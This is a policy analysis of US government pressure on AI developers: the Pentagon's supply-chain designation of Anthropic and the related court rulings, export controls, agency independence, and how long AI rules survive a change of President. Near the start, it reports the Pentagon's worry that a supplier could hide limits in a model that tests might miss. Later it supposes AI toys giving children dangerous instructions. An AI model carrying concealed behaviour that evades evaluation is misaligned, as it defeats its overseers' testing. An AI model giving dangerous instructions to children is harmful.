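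The government's lawyers also told Lin that AI models are too vast and opaque for the Pentagon to evaluate like hardware, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. A supplier that objected to some military uses might build hidden limits into a future version, and tests might miss them. Declining to buy Claude directly would not remove this risk, because other contractors could still include it in what they sell to the military.

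Because of that opacity, the Pentagon says it has to rely on trust, and it had lost trust in Anthropic. Michael said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, although Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) agrees that officials cannot end judicial review by invoking national security. But he thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

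Two of the three D.C. Circuit judges accepted much of this argument on September 25. They found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its conclusion about the risk (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). They interpreted "manipulate" as skilfully controlling something and "deny" as declining to allow it. A company could therefore be a risk without any bad motive, as explained in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis from the technology trade association CCIA.

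The statute lists "manipulate" alongside sabotage and malicious functions, which suggests that Congress had hostile acts in mind. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in dissent that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Her interpretation fits the text better. Ignoring motives does make some sense, because a soldier whose software fails is in the same danger whether the supplier meant well or not. But under the majority's interpretation, the Pentagon may be able to exclude any developer that openly insists on a safety limit the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

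### Retaliation and the First Amendment

The Pentagon can stop buying from a company because it dislikes the company's terms, but the First Amendment generally bars officials from punishing a company for criticising them. To prove retaliation, a company has to show that the Constitution protects what it said, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still win if it shows that it would have done the same without the speech.

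Lin found that Anthropic had proved all three points. Amodei had spoken publicly about surveillance and autonomous weapons, which are matters of public concern. The government argued that this was only a contract negotiation. Lin rejected that argument, citing National Rifle Association v. Vullo, a 2024 Supreme Court decision which held that officials can violate free speech rights by targeting a group's business relationships. The government did not dispute that the measures could discourage speech.

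The evidence of motive was unusually direct. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Trump had called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". Michael wrote in his four-page memo, the only risk analysis behind the designation, that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

The government made a serious argument that Anthropic's refusal of its contract terms may have caused the designation, since Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years and officials acted only after it refused. Lin was not persuaded, because Anthropic had worked under similar limits for two years without any recorded concern about its supply chain. Timing alone does not settle the question, since the refusal and the public criticism came within days of each other. The officials' own words are better evidence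 that criticism influenced them, and the refusal does not easily explain why the ban extended to civilian agencies and unrelated private business.

Other facts also weakened the government's account:

- **The technology.** Michael first warned that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during an operation. The company gave evidence that it could not reach a model once the military had installed it, and the government stopped relying on that claim. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model.
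- **The timing.** Michael's memo was dated March 2, three days after Hegseth announced the result. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."
- **The procedure.** The rules required a risk assessment from the Pentagon's intelligence chief, but Michael wrote it himself while he was negotiating with Anthropic. Hegseth did not explain to Congress which milder measures he had considered, as the law required.
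- **The boycott.** The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to forbid contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

Lin also held that Anthropic should have had notice of the accusations and a chance to answer them. But she ruled that Anthropic had failed to prove its claim that the President exceeded his constitutional powers by telling agencies to stop using its products.

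The D.C. Circuit majority rejected Anthropic's free-speech and due-process arguments. Its case was narrower than the other court's because it concerned only the designation under the 2018 act, but both cases arose from the same dispute. The limits on what the Pentagon can do to a supplier that criticises it therefore remain unsettled.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Defense Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) says the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government appealed against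 the March injunction in the California case, but both sides asked to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Axios also expected an appeal against the August ruling (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*).

### Telling a safety measure from a punishment

The export letter and the supply-chain designation came from different departments and addressed different risks, but in both cases officials acted against one company and gave the public few reasons. Lutnick's letter was secret until journalists obtained it. Anthropic did not see the factual basis for the Pentagon's designation until after it had sued.

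Both measures were also unstable. Lutnick reversed himself in 18 days. The Pentagon never withdrew its label, but other parts of the government acted as if it hardly mattered. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using the model.

Lin's first injunction came 27 days after Trump's post, too late to prevent the early damage. By then, defence contractors had begun to reconsider their use of Claude. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring, but that growth came after the injunction.

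A court victory may not undo such losses, and a later defeat can bring them back. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider removing Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

Outsiders cannot read officials' minds, but they can compare what officials do with the danger they describe. Five tests would help.

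| Test | Export letter | Supply-chain label |
|---|---|---|
| Does the measure fit the danger? | Partly: officials feared certain foreign militaries but restricted all foreigners | Excluding Claude from military systems fits; the civilian ban and the boycott do not |
| Would a similar rival get the same treatment? | Unclear: two weeks later, OpenAI got a request instead of an order | Rival models are just as opaque, but Anthropic insisted on limits that the Pentagon rejected |
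| Did the analysis come before the decision? | Apparently: officials were responding to a new warning | No: the memo came after the announcement |
| Can the company fix the problem? | Apparently: technical talks led to a withdrawal | Doubtful: officials argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract said |
| Do officials act as if the danger is real? | Mostly: they let selected American organisations back in first | No: they kept negotiating and sought to use Mythos |

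By these tests, the letter looks more like a hurried and badly designed security measure than a punishment. The government's earlier treatment of Anthropic is a reason for suspicion, but OpenAI's experience suggests that officials were worried about powerful hacking models in general. The civilian ban and the boycott look like punishment. The narrower decision to keep Claude out of military systems is easier to defend, because an army may reasonably prefer a supplier that accepts its terms. But it could have made that choice without calling Anthropic a security threat.

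The tests have limits. Secret intelligence could justify a measure that looks excessive to outsiders, and an official who wants to punish a company may still be right that its product is dangerous. The tests work best when the government publishes at least an unclassified summary of its reasons.

### Other leverage, and why companies comply

The government can also influence AI companies through financial deals. In August 2025 the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chip sales in China in return for export licences. The same month, the government agreed to take a stake of about 10 per cent in Intel, another chipmaker. Such deals give it a financial interest in decisions it is supposed to make on security grounds. Refusing a licence may lose the government revenue, and restricting a rival of a company it partly owns may raise the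 value of its shares.

Contract terms may affect more companies. In a memorandum of June 5, 2026, the President told defence and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where the law allows, with companies that show a pattern of acting against the memorandum's AI policies. *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) points out that this applies even to companies that are only subcontractors. Chatham House describes the targets as companies that limit how the government uses their technology. If that is right, the demand that Anthropic refused is now close to a general condition of national-security work.

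Tillipman also explains how an agency can make a voluntary scheme hard to refuse. The agency could give bidders a better score if their models have been through the government's voluntary review. Once most bidders have done so, it can make the review a minimum condition. Contractors may then pass the condition on to their own suppliers. The Energy Department already requires contractors to pass on its clause on "unbiased" AI, so a developer that has never signed a federal contract can still face federal terms through a customer.

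Companies often have good reasons to accept a request they could legally refuse. Those that cooperate early can help write the terms, and a voluntary scheme that works is a good argument against a compulsory one. Anthropic itself praised the June order on early access to models. Compliance therefore does not prove that the government has threatened anyone.

But the government is also the largest customer, writes the rules, and decides who may sell to it. A company that refuses one request may worry about an unrelated licence or contract, even if no official mentions it. Tillipman argues that the other developers learned the consequences of defiance by watching what happened to Anthropic.

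The time a lawsuit takes adds to the pressure on a company. Anthropic could fight the Pentagon's label in court for months because the injunction kept most of its business going. But the June letter had cut off every customer's access to Anthropic's newest models. Fable 5 might have been out of date by the time Anthropic could have won a lawsuit over the letter, so the company had a strong reason to negotiate.

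## Does political control make enforcement less consistent?

Political control makes enforcement less consistent over time. Studies of other federal agencies show that an agency's output can change within weeks of a new appointment. There is much less evidence on whether political control makes an agency treat similar companies differently at the same time, because most studies count decisions or rate programmes rather than comparing companies.

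An agency that drops half its cases against every AI developer after an election is inconsistent over time, but it has not favoured anyone. When Anthropic got an export-control letter in June 2026 and OpenAI got only a request two weeks later, the worry was favouritism, and an agency's yearly totals cannot show whether that worry was justified.

### What happens when a President appoints a new chair?

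Wood and Waterman (1991), in *The Dynamics of Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, tracked the output of seven federal agencies through the late Carter and early Reagan years. In all seven, output changed after political events. New appointments had the largest effect, ahead of budget changes, legislation, signals from Congress and reorganisations.

*What Do We Do with Applied Research?* (Waterman and Wood, 1992) examines trucking regulation by the Interstate Commerce Commission, an independent agency. A new trucking firm needed a certificate from the commission, and under a 1935 law it had to show that it was fit to provide a service and that no existing firm could provide the same one. For about 40 years the commission issued few certificates, which protected established firms from competition. President Carter's chairmen loosened the procedures, and in July 1980 Congress wrote many of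 their changes into law. Over the next year, the commission issued between 2,000 and 6,000 certificates a month, up from about 1,000.

President Reagan had campaigned as a deregulator, but he also had the support of the Teamsters, a union that opposed competition in trucking. In June 1981 he appointed Reese Taylor, who reputedly had close ties to the union, as chairman. The number of certificates fell by 28 per cent the next month and eventually settled 66 per cent below its earlier level. Taylor and other officials said the market was full. Waterman and Wood answered that a full market would have caused a gradual decline, but this one was abrupt and began when Taylor arrived.

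Their method, an interrupted time series, compares monthly figures before and after a known event, allowing for ordinary fluctuations. It is better at dating a change than at isolating the cause. A recession began in the summer of 1981, although Waterman and Wood report that they considered and ruled out a sudden economic shock. They also counted the certificates the commission issued, not the applications it refused, so some of the fall may reflect weaker demand. Taylor probably did cause much of the fall, since he also removed or sidelined staff who had supported deregulation.

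This history complicates the case for both sides of the argument about independence. The commissioners were legally protected from dismissal, yet Reagan changed the agency's behaviour just by choosing its chairman. But the commission had served the established trucking firms for decades until a President intervened. In *Presidential Management of the Bureaucracy*, Rothenberg credits presidential management, not pressure from interest groups, with dismantling the old system. Presidential control therefore ended a bad policy that independence had preserved, then partly restored it.

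The FTC is similar enough to the trucking regulator for the lesson to apply. Its priorities on AI would probably have shifted after the 2024 election even if the Supreme Court had kept removal protection, and the Rytr reversal came before the Court ruled. But nobody could repeat the statistical test on AI cases, because the trucking regulator made thousands of similar decisions a month, while the FTC's whole AI sweep in 2024 consisted of five complaints about quite different products.

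Career staff can slow such a change. *Principals, bureaucrats, and responsiveness in Clean Air enforcements* followed the Environmental Protection Agency's clean-air enforcement month by month from 1977 to 1985. According to adambrown.info's notes on the study, the Reagan administration reduced enforcement for a while, but the agency pushed back hard. The resistance depended on a large staff with established duties, not on removal protection, since the EPA is an executive agency. The Center has neither a large staff nor any existing enforcement cases to pursue.

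### Which legal protections keep the White House out?

Protection from dismissal may matter less than the fight over it suggests. *What Makes an Agency Independent?* (Selin 2013) uses a statistical model of 50 legal features to give each of 321 federal agencies and bureaus two scores. The first measures limits on who may lead the agency and how they can be removed, including fixed terms and for-cause protection. The second measures how free the agency's decisions are from outside review. Agencies score higher on the second if, for instance, they bypass OMB, send their own lawyers to court or raise their own money.

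The scores can differ widely for the same agency. The law puts few limits on who runs the Federal Aviation Administration but shields many of its decisions from review, while NASA has the opposite combination.

Selin then compared her scores with a 2007–08 survey in which nearly 2,400 federal executives rated the White House's influence over their agency's policies from 0 to 4. She had both kinds of data for 86 agencies. Executives reported less White House influence where the law shielded policy from review. Her model predicts a rating of 3.7 for an agency built like the White House drug-policy office and 2.5 for one built like the Federal Reserve. Limits on who leads an agency made no detectable difference to these ratings.

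If that is right, Executive Order 14215, which brought the commissions' draft rules under White House review in February 2025, may have reduced their independence more than the Slaughter decision did. Selin's study is good evidence that review matters, but it is weak evidence that removal protection doesn't, because it measured only influence that officials noticed. A loyal chair may, as she acknowledges, do what the President wants without being asked, and the staff may then report no interference. Also, only a third of the executives answered the survey, and it predates the laws she coded by about five years.

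Officials can also adjust before anyone threatens them. A 1982 article on the FTC, now in the Cato Institute's online archive, argued that rare and superficial hearings in Congress do not prove that an agency is independent. Congress seldom has to act if officials fear what it could do. The same logic applies to a President's power to dismiss commissioners. A long period without dismissals could mean that the White House is leaving the FTC alone, or that nobody at the FTC dares to disagree with it. Selin notes that even the Securities and Exchange Commission, which has strong formal protection on both measures, followed presidential preferences after the 2008 financial crisis.

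Her scores cover only what the law provides, but AI oversight relies heavily on informal requests. A White House call asking a developer to delay a launch would not show up in either score. The Center does resemble the bureaus in her data that have no statute of their own. These bureaus score lowest on the independence of their leaders, because an administration can easily reorganise or close them.

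### Do political appointees run programmes worse than career managers?

Consistent enforcement also requires competent management, since an agency that loses track of its past decisions will struggle to treat like cases alike. *Testing Pendleton's Premise* (Lewis 2007), the best-known comparison of appointees with career managers, uses the George W. Bush administration's ratings of 614 federal programmes. OMB and the agencies answered 25 to 30 yes-or-no questions about each programme, which produced a score from 0 to 100. Results counted for half of the score, and purpose, planning and management for the rest.

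Programmes run by political appointees scored five or six points lower than those run by career managers, after Lewis controlled for programme type, budget and political origins. Career managers had been in their jobs for an average of 38 months, compared with 20 for Senate-confirmed appointees. About 71 per cent of career managers had previously worked in the same bureau, compared with 25 per cent of those appointees. Longer service and experience in the bureau were associated with better scores. Appointees had more education and more varied careers, but neither was associated with better scores.

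Lewis also found that programmes scored 11 or 12 points higher if the person in charge served a fixed term. Having a commission at the top made no clear difference. This supports fixed terms more than commissions, but only 7 per cent of the programmes had a fixed-term chief, so a few well-run bureaus could have strongly affected the result.

The gap between appointees and career managers is modest. Lewis compares it to moving from the 5th percentile of programmes to the 10th. It was no longer statistically significant when he replaced the numerical scores with OMB's broad grades, such as "adequate" or "effective", and included all his controls. OMB, a White House office, also helped to set the scores. Programmes that began under Democratic presidents scored about 3.5 points lower, which hints at political bias. But if OMB also favoured the President's appointees, the true gap would be larger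 than the measured one.

Presidents might also give appointees the hardest programmes, or appoint people who want a programme to fail. Lewis (2011) discusses both possibilities in *Web Appendix for "Testing Pendleton's Premise"*. His further tests did not overturn the result, but they cannot completely rule out either explanation. Only about 7 per cent of the programmes were regulatory. The scores measure how well someone managed a programme, and good management is necessary for fair enforcement but far from sufficient.

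The finding about short tenures is the most relevant to AI testing, since the Center has lost three directors since early 2025. Lewis's result on outside experience is less likely to apply to AI, because knowledge of frontier models goes out of date within months. A researcher who recently left a developer may understand the newest models better than a manager with ten years in government. For AI testing, continuity in records and methods may matter more than one person's long service.

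### Does it help if staff agree with the President?

Shared aims do seem to improve performance. *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (Spenkuch, Teso and Xu, 2021) compared the same officials overseeing federal contracts before and after a change of President, so that differences in how careful each person was would not distort the result. When an official's politics differed from the President's, cost overruns were on average 8 per cent higher than the mean overrun. For example, if contracts typically ran $100,000 over budget, that official's would run about $108,000 over.

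The researchers think morale explains the difference, because officials who disagree with the administration are less motivated. Morale is harder to observe than a contract's final cost, so this explanation is less certain than the measured difference. The study still gives supporters of presidential control a good argument that a government works better if its staff believe in what it is doing.

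Most civil servants stay when the presidency changes hands, however, so an administration acting on that argument would have to replace many of them to achieve agreement, and the next administration would have to do it again. Each round would lose the experience that Lewis found valuable. Safety testing also differs from contracting, because everyone agrees that a contract running over budget is bad, but a safety test may produce a result that the President does not want. A tester who shares the President's aims might work harder but be slower to report that result.

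The procurement finding applies most directly to the officials who buy AI for the government, since contracts are one of the main ways the government imposes conditions on developers. The finding does not show whether those officials choose suppliers fairly.

### Who leaves after an election?

An ordinary change of President affects turnover among senior career officials much more than among other staff. *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the U.S. Federal Government* (Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis, 2016) analysed personnel records from 1988 to 2011. The records covered 3.5 million employees and four presidential transitions, according to *Bureaucratic 'Churn' after Presidential Elections*, a summary by the paper's publisher, the National Bureau of Economic Research. Most agencies' workforces remained stable. But in some agencies whose outlook differed sharply from the President's, political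 factors raised turnover among senior career staff by an estimated 30.9 per cent over an administration's first three years.

That figure is a relative increase, so if 10 in 100 senior officials would have left anyway, about 13 would leave under these conditions. The estimate also combines several influences, including the election, the new President's priorities and ideological differences, so it doesn't describe a typical agency.

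The records end in 2011, so they do not cover the federal job losses of 2025 and 2026. They also mostly capture people who chose to leave or stay, but the second Trump administration has dismissed staff, reorganised agencies and reclassified jobs as well. Its actions have often affected different people. At NIST, for instance, early plans for cuts targeted about 500 recent hires, whereas in the older data senior officials were the most likely to leave.

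Bolton and his co-authors' explanation of why people leave is more useful for AI than their percentage. They assume officials weigh pay, influence over policy and agreement with the agency's aims against a job elsewhere. AI specialists can earn far more at a developer, so a model tester could quit over a loss of influence that a contracts officer would tolerate.

### How has the nuclear regulator changed since 2025?

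The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, is a closer comparison because its work is technical and concerns rare but very serious accidents. For decades the White House did not review its rules. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which supports advanced reactors, gives three reasons for this: the rules need specialised knowledge, frequent political changes could harm critical infrastructure, and the public has to trust the result. All three would apply to a regulator of frontier models.

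President Trump has changed much of this since early 2025. As Camacho (2026), in *How the NRC lost its independence*, reported for E&E News, he dismissed a Democratic commissioner, required White House review of all the commission's draft rules and passed some of its authority to the Energy Department. Other changes followed from Executive Order 14300 of May 2025 or from turnover at the top:

- **Licensing.** The order told the commission to decide on reactor licences within 18 months and to promote nuclear technology as well as safety, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump's overhaul of Nuclear Regulatory Commission spurs fears of more delays*.
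- **Outside advice.** The order also shrank the committee of experts that advises on reactor safety to "the minimum necessary" for its legal duties, in a passage that Energy Central quotes.
- **Leadership.** By mid-July 2025 the commission had three members, no acting chair and a smaller workforce, according to Nuclear News' *NRC confronts "unprecedented position"* (2025). A Republican commissioner, Annie Caputo, announced her resignation two weeks later.
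- **Senior staff.** The commission was back to five members in January 2026 and had a new chair, but ten director-level posts had no permanent holder. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *With a New Chair and Full Commission, NRC Enters 2026* (2026), notes that the head of reactor regulation was among them.
- **Structure.** In February the commission announced a large reorganisation to speed up its decisions, as described in Nuclear News' *NRC reorganization aims to speed up licensing* (2026).

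Three current officials told E&E News anonymously that the commission now makes major decisions only with the consent of the White House or the Energy Department, and sometimes at their direction. Allison Macfarlane, who chaired it under President Obama, said that such influence "affects the safety of the public". Nearly a dozen experts and industry officials warned Axios (2025) that the public could lose confidence in the regulator. That could hurt reactor companies, which have to persuade communities to live near their plants.

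Camacho reports that the administration says the changes will reduce red tape and speed up construction. Others doubt that the commission has lost as much independence as critics claim. Stein, in *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate*, argues that it was never wholly independent and that this is not necessarily a problem. *Maintaining the Credibility and Independence of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2026) contends that the commission has sped up licensing while working to preserve its independence and technical rigour. The new chair, Ho Nieh, also won confirmation with bipartisan support, according to the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *Hearing to Examine NRC's Proposed FY 2027 Budget* (2026).

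Greater independence from the President had not kept the older commission free of industry influence or made it quick to act. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight, accused it of a "pro-industry tilt" and found that some high-priority safety issues had remained open for nearly 20 years.

Slow reviews can have benefits, however. *Uranium Triangle* (2022), a statistical study of American reactors, found that 1 per cent more time in licence review was associated with 0.4 per cent fewer reportable safety events a month. This is a reason to be cautious about a fixed deadline, but it does not prove that longer reviews made reactors safer. Reactors that spent longer in review may have differed in other ways, and some delay surely does nothing to improve safety.

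It is too early to measure whether the changes since 2025 have made reactors less safe, because new plants take years to build and serious accidents are rare. The changes have a mixed effect on consistency. An 18-month limit applies to every applicant and could make treatment more even. Requiring White House consent gives well-connected applicants another place to lobby, which creates an opportunity for favouritism but does not show that any has occurred.

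### Why would AI be harder to judge?

The nuclear regulator still has legal powers and established procedures that no federal body has for frontier models.

| | Reactors | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | The operator needs a federal licence | No federal law requires one |
| Information | The applicant must supply it | Developers mostly choose what to share |
| Standards | Published safety rules | An unpublished framework and a classified benchmark |
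| Pace | A licence review can take 18 months or more | Leading developers replace their models every few months |

These differences probably leave more room for inconsistent enforcement in AI than in nuclear power. If the NRC licensed a reactor that broke its published rules, a rival or a local group could cite the rule in court. An official who wants to favour one AI developer may only have to ask its competitor to wait. A two-week delay would barely matter to a reactor that will run for decades, but an AI developer could lose a good part of its lead in that time.

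The Center depends on developers' voluntary cooperation, whereas a reactor owner must admit the commission's inspectors even if it distrusts the commission. If only favoured companies cooperated fully, the government would know less about other companies' models, which it would have more reason to suspect.

Innocent explanations for uneven enforcement are also more plausible in AI because the technology changes so quickly. Trucking changed little in the month after Taylor took over, so the sudden fall in certificates needed a political explanation. But a new AI model may have abilities that no earlier model had, and officials who treat it more strictly than the last one may be responding to a greater danger. Two companies' models can also differ in ways that only the testers know about.

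Better records would help analysts tell whether enforcement changed because of politics or because of the danger a model posed. Waterman and Wood proposed in 1992 that every agency, including the independent commissions, regularly report its output to a non-partisan office in Congress, so that analysts could see when enforcement changed and what had happened just before. There are so few AI cases that totals would be of little use, so the office would need the date of each test, request, delay and restriction, the company involved, and what officials knew about the model at the time.

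## Which AI rules survive a change of President?

AI rules are most likely to survive a change of President if Congress or a state legislature wrote them into law. A new President can revoke an executive order on the first day in office and abandon a voluntary scheme almost as quickly. Repealing an ordinary regulation usually takes a year or more, and the agency may then have to defend the repeal in court. Since 2023, the Biden and Trump administrations have relied mainly on executive orders and voluntary schemes for AI safety.

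The table starts with the instruments that are easiest to undo. The times are rough estimates.

| Instrument | How to undo it | Usual time | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The President signs another order | A day | Biden's 2023 order on AI safety |
| Voluntary agreement | Either side stops cooperating | Days | The Center's testing agreements with developers |
| Agency guidance | The agency withdraws or rewrites it, sometimes after White House review | Days to months | OMB's 2024 memos on how agencies use and buy AI |
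| Consent order | The FTC votes to reopen it after giving the company notice | One to four months | The Rytr settlement |
| Regulation made after public comment | The agency proposes a repeal, takes comments, gives its reasons and defends them if someone sues | One to three years | The FTC's 2024 rule on fake reviews, which covers AI-written ones |
| Statute | Congress passes a repeal and the President signs it, or a court strikes the statute down | Years, if ever | The TAKE IT DOWN Act |

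An executive order can still outlast the President who signed it. Trump's December 2020 order on trustworthy AI in federal agencies stayed in force throughout Biden's presidency because Biden chose not to revoke it. A regulation can also stay on the books after officials have stopped enforcing it.

### Biden's 2023 order and what outlived it

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, gave federal agencies more than 100 tasks. Its most demanding provision was a reporting requirement for developers of the most powerful models. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have required these reports every quarter.

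By then, OMB had told departments to appoint chief AI officers and to test any AI that could affect people's rights or safety. NIST had written guidance on the risks of generative AI, and the National Science Foundation had begun a pilot programme that gives researchers computing power and data. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who leads the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, told MeriTalk that agencies had "invested significant time" in guidance for particular sectors, and that this work was largely in line with Trump's first-term priorities.

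Trump had promised during his campaign to revoke the order, and he did so within hours of returning to office, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety* (2025). He did this through the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which cancelled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda. In its opening section he criticised diversity programmes and border policy, but he gave no specific reason for ending the AI order. A court would almost certainly reject an agency's repeal of a regulation with so little explanation, but no court reviews a President's reasons for revoking an order.

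Three days later, Trump signed a second order that made it policy to remove barriers to AI development. According to the National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order’s Revocation Remains Uncertain*, he told his advisers to identify any action under Biden's order that was, or might be, inconsistent with the new policy. Some of the work done under Biden's order therefore remained after January 20, and officials could keep, rewrite or drop each piece separately.

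The reporting requirement ended at once because it depended on Biden's order. If the Commerce Department had finished its regulation in time, revoking the order would not have removed the regulation. The department would have had to repeal it separately, though new leaders could have stopped enforcing it in the meantime. But the department took more than ten months to propose the regulation, and the reporting requirement, the most demanding federal duty on frontier developers, lapsed before anyone had given it a firmer legal basis.

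OMB's instructions to agencies lasted better. Trump ordered OMB to revise its two memos, but the replacements it issued in April 2025 kept the chief AI officers, the public lists of how each agency uses AI, and testing before agencies rely on AI for "high-impact" decisions. This is largely because a 2020 statute requires OMB to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI and a 2022 statute requires the lists. Trump could therefore change the guidance but could not lawfully withdraw it without a replacement.

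The AI Safety Institute, by contrast, survived because the Trump administration also wanted to know whether models could help with cyberattacks and weapons. In the week Biden's order was revoked, the Conference Board, a business research group, pointed out that the institute had a separate legal basis, but was unsure whether the institute would continue. That basis was only the Commerce Secretary's general authority, so Secretary Lutnick could have closed the institute at any time. He kept it, but renamed it and narrowed its mission.

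Other work also survived because Trump shared its aims. His first-day list left out a Biden order that eased the construction of data centres on federal land, and he replaced it only in July 2025, with an order that also promoted construction. The research computing pilot continued too. Most of the work that survived without a statute was work the new President wanted anyway, so a safety rule that restrains an industry he wants to promote would have little protection without one.

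### The export rule of January 2025

On January 13, 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to export certain advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with easier terms for 18 allies and partners and quantity limits for most other countries. According to Steptoe, it would also have imposed the first export controls on model weights. These covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold in Biden's 2023 order.

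Companies had until May 15 to comply with the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework. On May 13, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, arguing that it would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with other countries. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) says that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told his enforcement officials not to apply it. The bureau promised to publish a formal rescission notice and issue a replacement rule later.

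This regulation was easier to undo than a regulation is supposed to be, because the department had issued it as an interim final rule, taking public comments only after publication, and companies had barely begun to rely on it. Export controls are also easier to undo in general, because Congress exempted them from most of the ordinary requirements on public comment and from most court review. The exemption lets officials respond quickly to a foreign threat. It also let the Commerce Department impose and lift its June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's models within 18 days.

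The government's strongest existing power over frontier models is therefore among its least durable. An administration that wanted lasting controls on model weights would probably need Congress to pass them as law, since a regulation under the current export law can disappear as fast as this one did.

### What slows down a reversal

Most other regulations are harder to repeal. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency that wants to repeal a regulation must normally publish a proposal, invite comments and answer the important ones. The Supreme Court confirmed in Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association (2015) that an agency must use the same procedure to repeal a rule as it used to make it. An agency can skip these steps for "good cause", such as an emergency. In April 2025, Trump told agencies to use this exception to repeal rules they considered unlawful, but courts have generally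 interpreted it narrowly.

The agency must also give adequate reasons. In 1983 the Supreme Court overturned the Reagan administration's repeal of a rule that required cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts. Regulators had decided that automatic seat belts would save few lives, but had not explained why they did not require airbags instead.

The Court said in FCC v. Fox (2009) that an agency changing its policy must acknowledge the change and give good reasons for it, but does not have to prove that the new policy is better than the old one. The agency needs a fuller explanation if the new policy contradicts its earlier findings of fact, or if people have made serious commitments based on the old policy.

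Good technical evidence makes a safety rule harder to reverse as well as more accurate. Suppose the Consumer Product Safety Commission had tested AI toys, found that many of them gave children dangerous instructions, and required manufacturers to fix the problem. A later commission could decide that the rule cost too much, but it could not ignore the test results. Manufacturers that had spent money on compliance could also argue that the commission owed them a better explanation for the change.

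The Congressional Review Act of 1996 mostly speeds up reversals. It lets Congress cancel a new regulation by a simple majority in each house, without the 60 votes that most bills need in the Senate, if the President signs the resolution. When an agency finishes a rule in the last months of a presidency, the next Congress gets a new period to cancel it. Congress cancelled only one rule this way before 2017, then 16 in 2017 and 2018. After a cancellation, the agency may not issue a rule that is "substantially the same" unless Congress passes a law allowing it.

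An administration that wants an AI safety regulation to last should therefore finish it by about the middle of its final year. That deadline is hard to meet when the subject changes so quickly, especially since the White House can take up to 120 days to review the proposed rule and then reviews the final version as well. The act can also help preserve a safety rule, because a new Congress and President could use it to cancel a repeal made in the last months of the outgoing administration.

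Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo (2024) also limits reversals. For 40 years, under a doctrine called Chevron deference, courts had accepted any reasonable agency interpretation of an unclear statute, so a new administration could adopt a different reasonable interpretation and expect courts to accept it too. In Loper Bright, the Supreme Court ended this practice and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means.

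Internet regulation illustrates the difference. The Federal Communications Commission decided in 2015 that federal law let it regulate broadband providers much as it regulates telephone companies. It reversed itself in 2017 and changed back in 2024. In January 2025 a federal appeals court, applying Loper Bright, held that the 2024 interpretation was wrong, so a future commission cannot simply return to it.

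This gives companies more stable law, but it does not favour safety regulation. Congress wrote most of the relevant statutes before anyone had built a frontier model, and a judge who reads them without deferring to the agency may find that they don't cover such models. An AI rule with a clear statutory basis is now harder for the next President to reinterpret, but courts may strike down a rule based on a creative reading of an old statute before the next President can repeal it.

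None of these laws and precedents protects a voluntary scheme. A future President could end the June 2026 order on early access to models without inviting comments, giving reasons or asking Congress, and neither the companies nor the public could sue to keep it. The September accord has no more protection than the order. Companies may continue voluntary measures on their own, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they kept sharing models with the government after Biden left office, but that depends on their continued interest.

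The limits also do little when an agency keeps a rule but stops enforcing it. Since Heckler v. Chaney (1985), courts have presumed that they should not review an agency's decision not to act on a violation. So even a statute will work under a hostile President only if someone outside the administration can enforce it.

### State laws on frontier models

A President cannot revoke a state law or dismiss the state attorney general who enforces it. An executive order has no direct effect on the law, though Congress can override it, a court can strike it down, and the state's legislature can repeal it.

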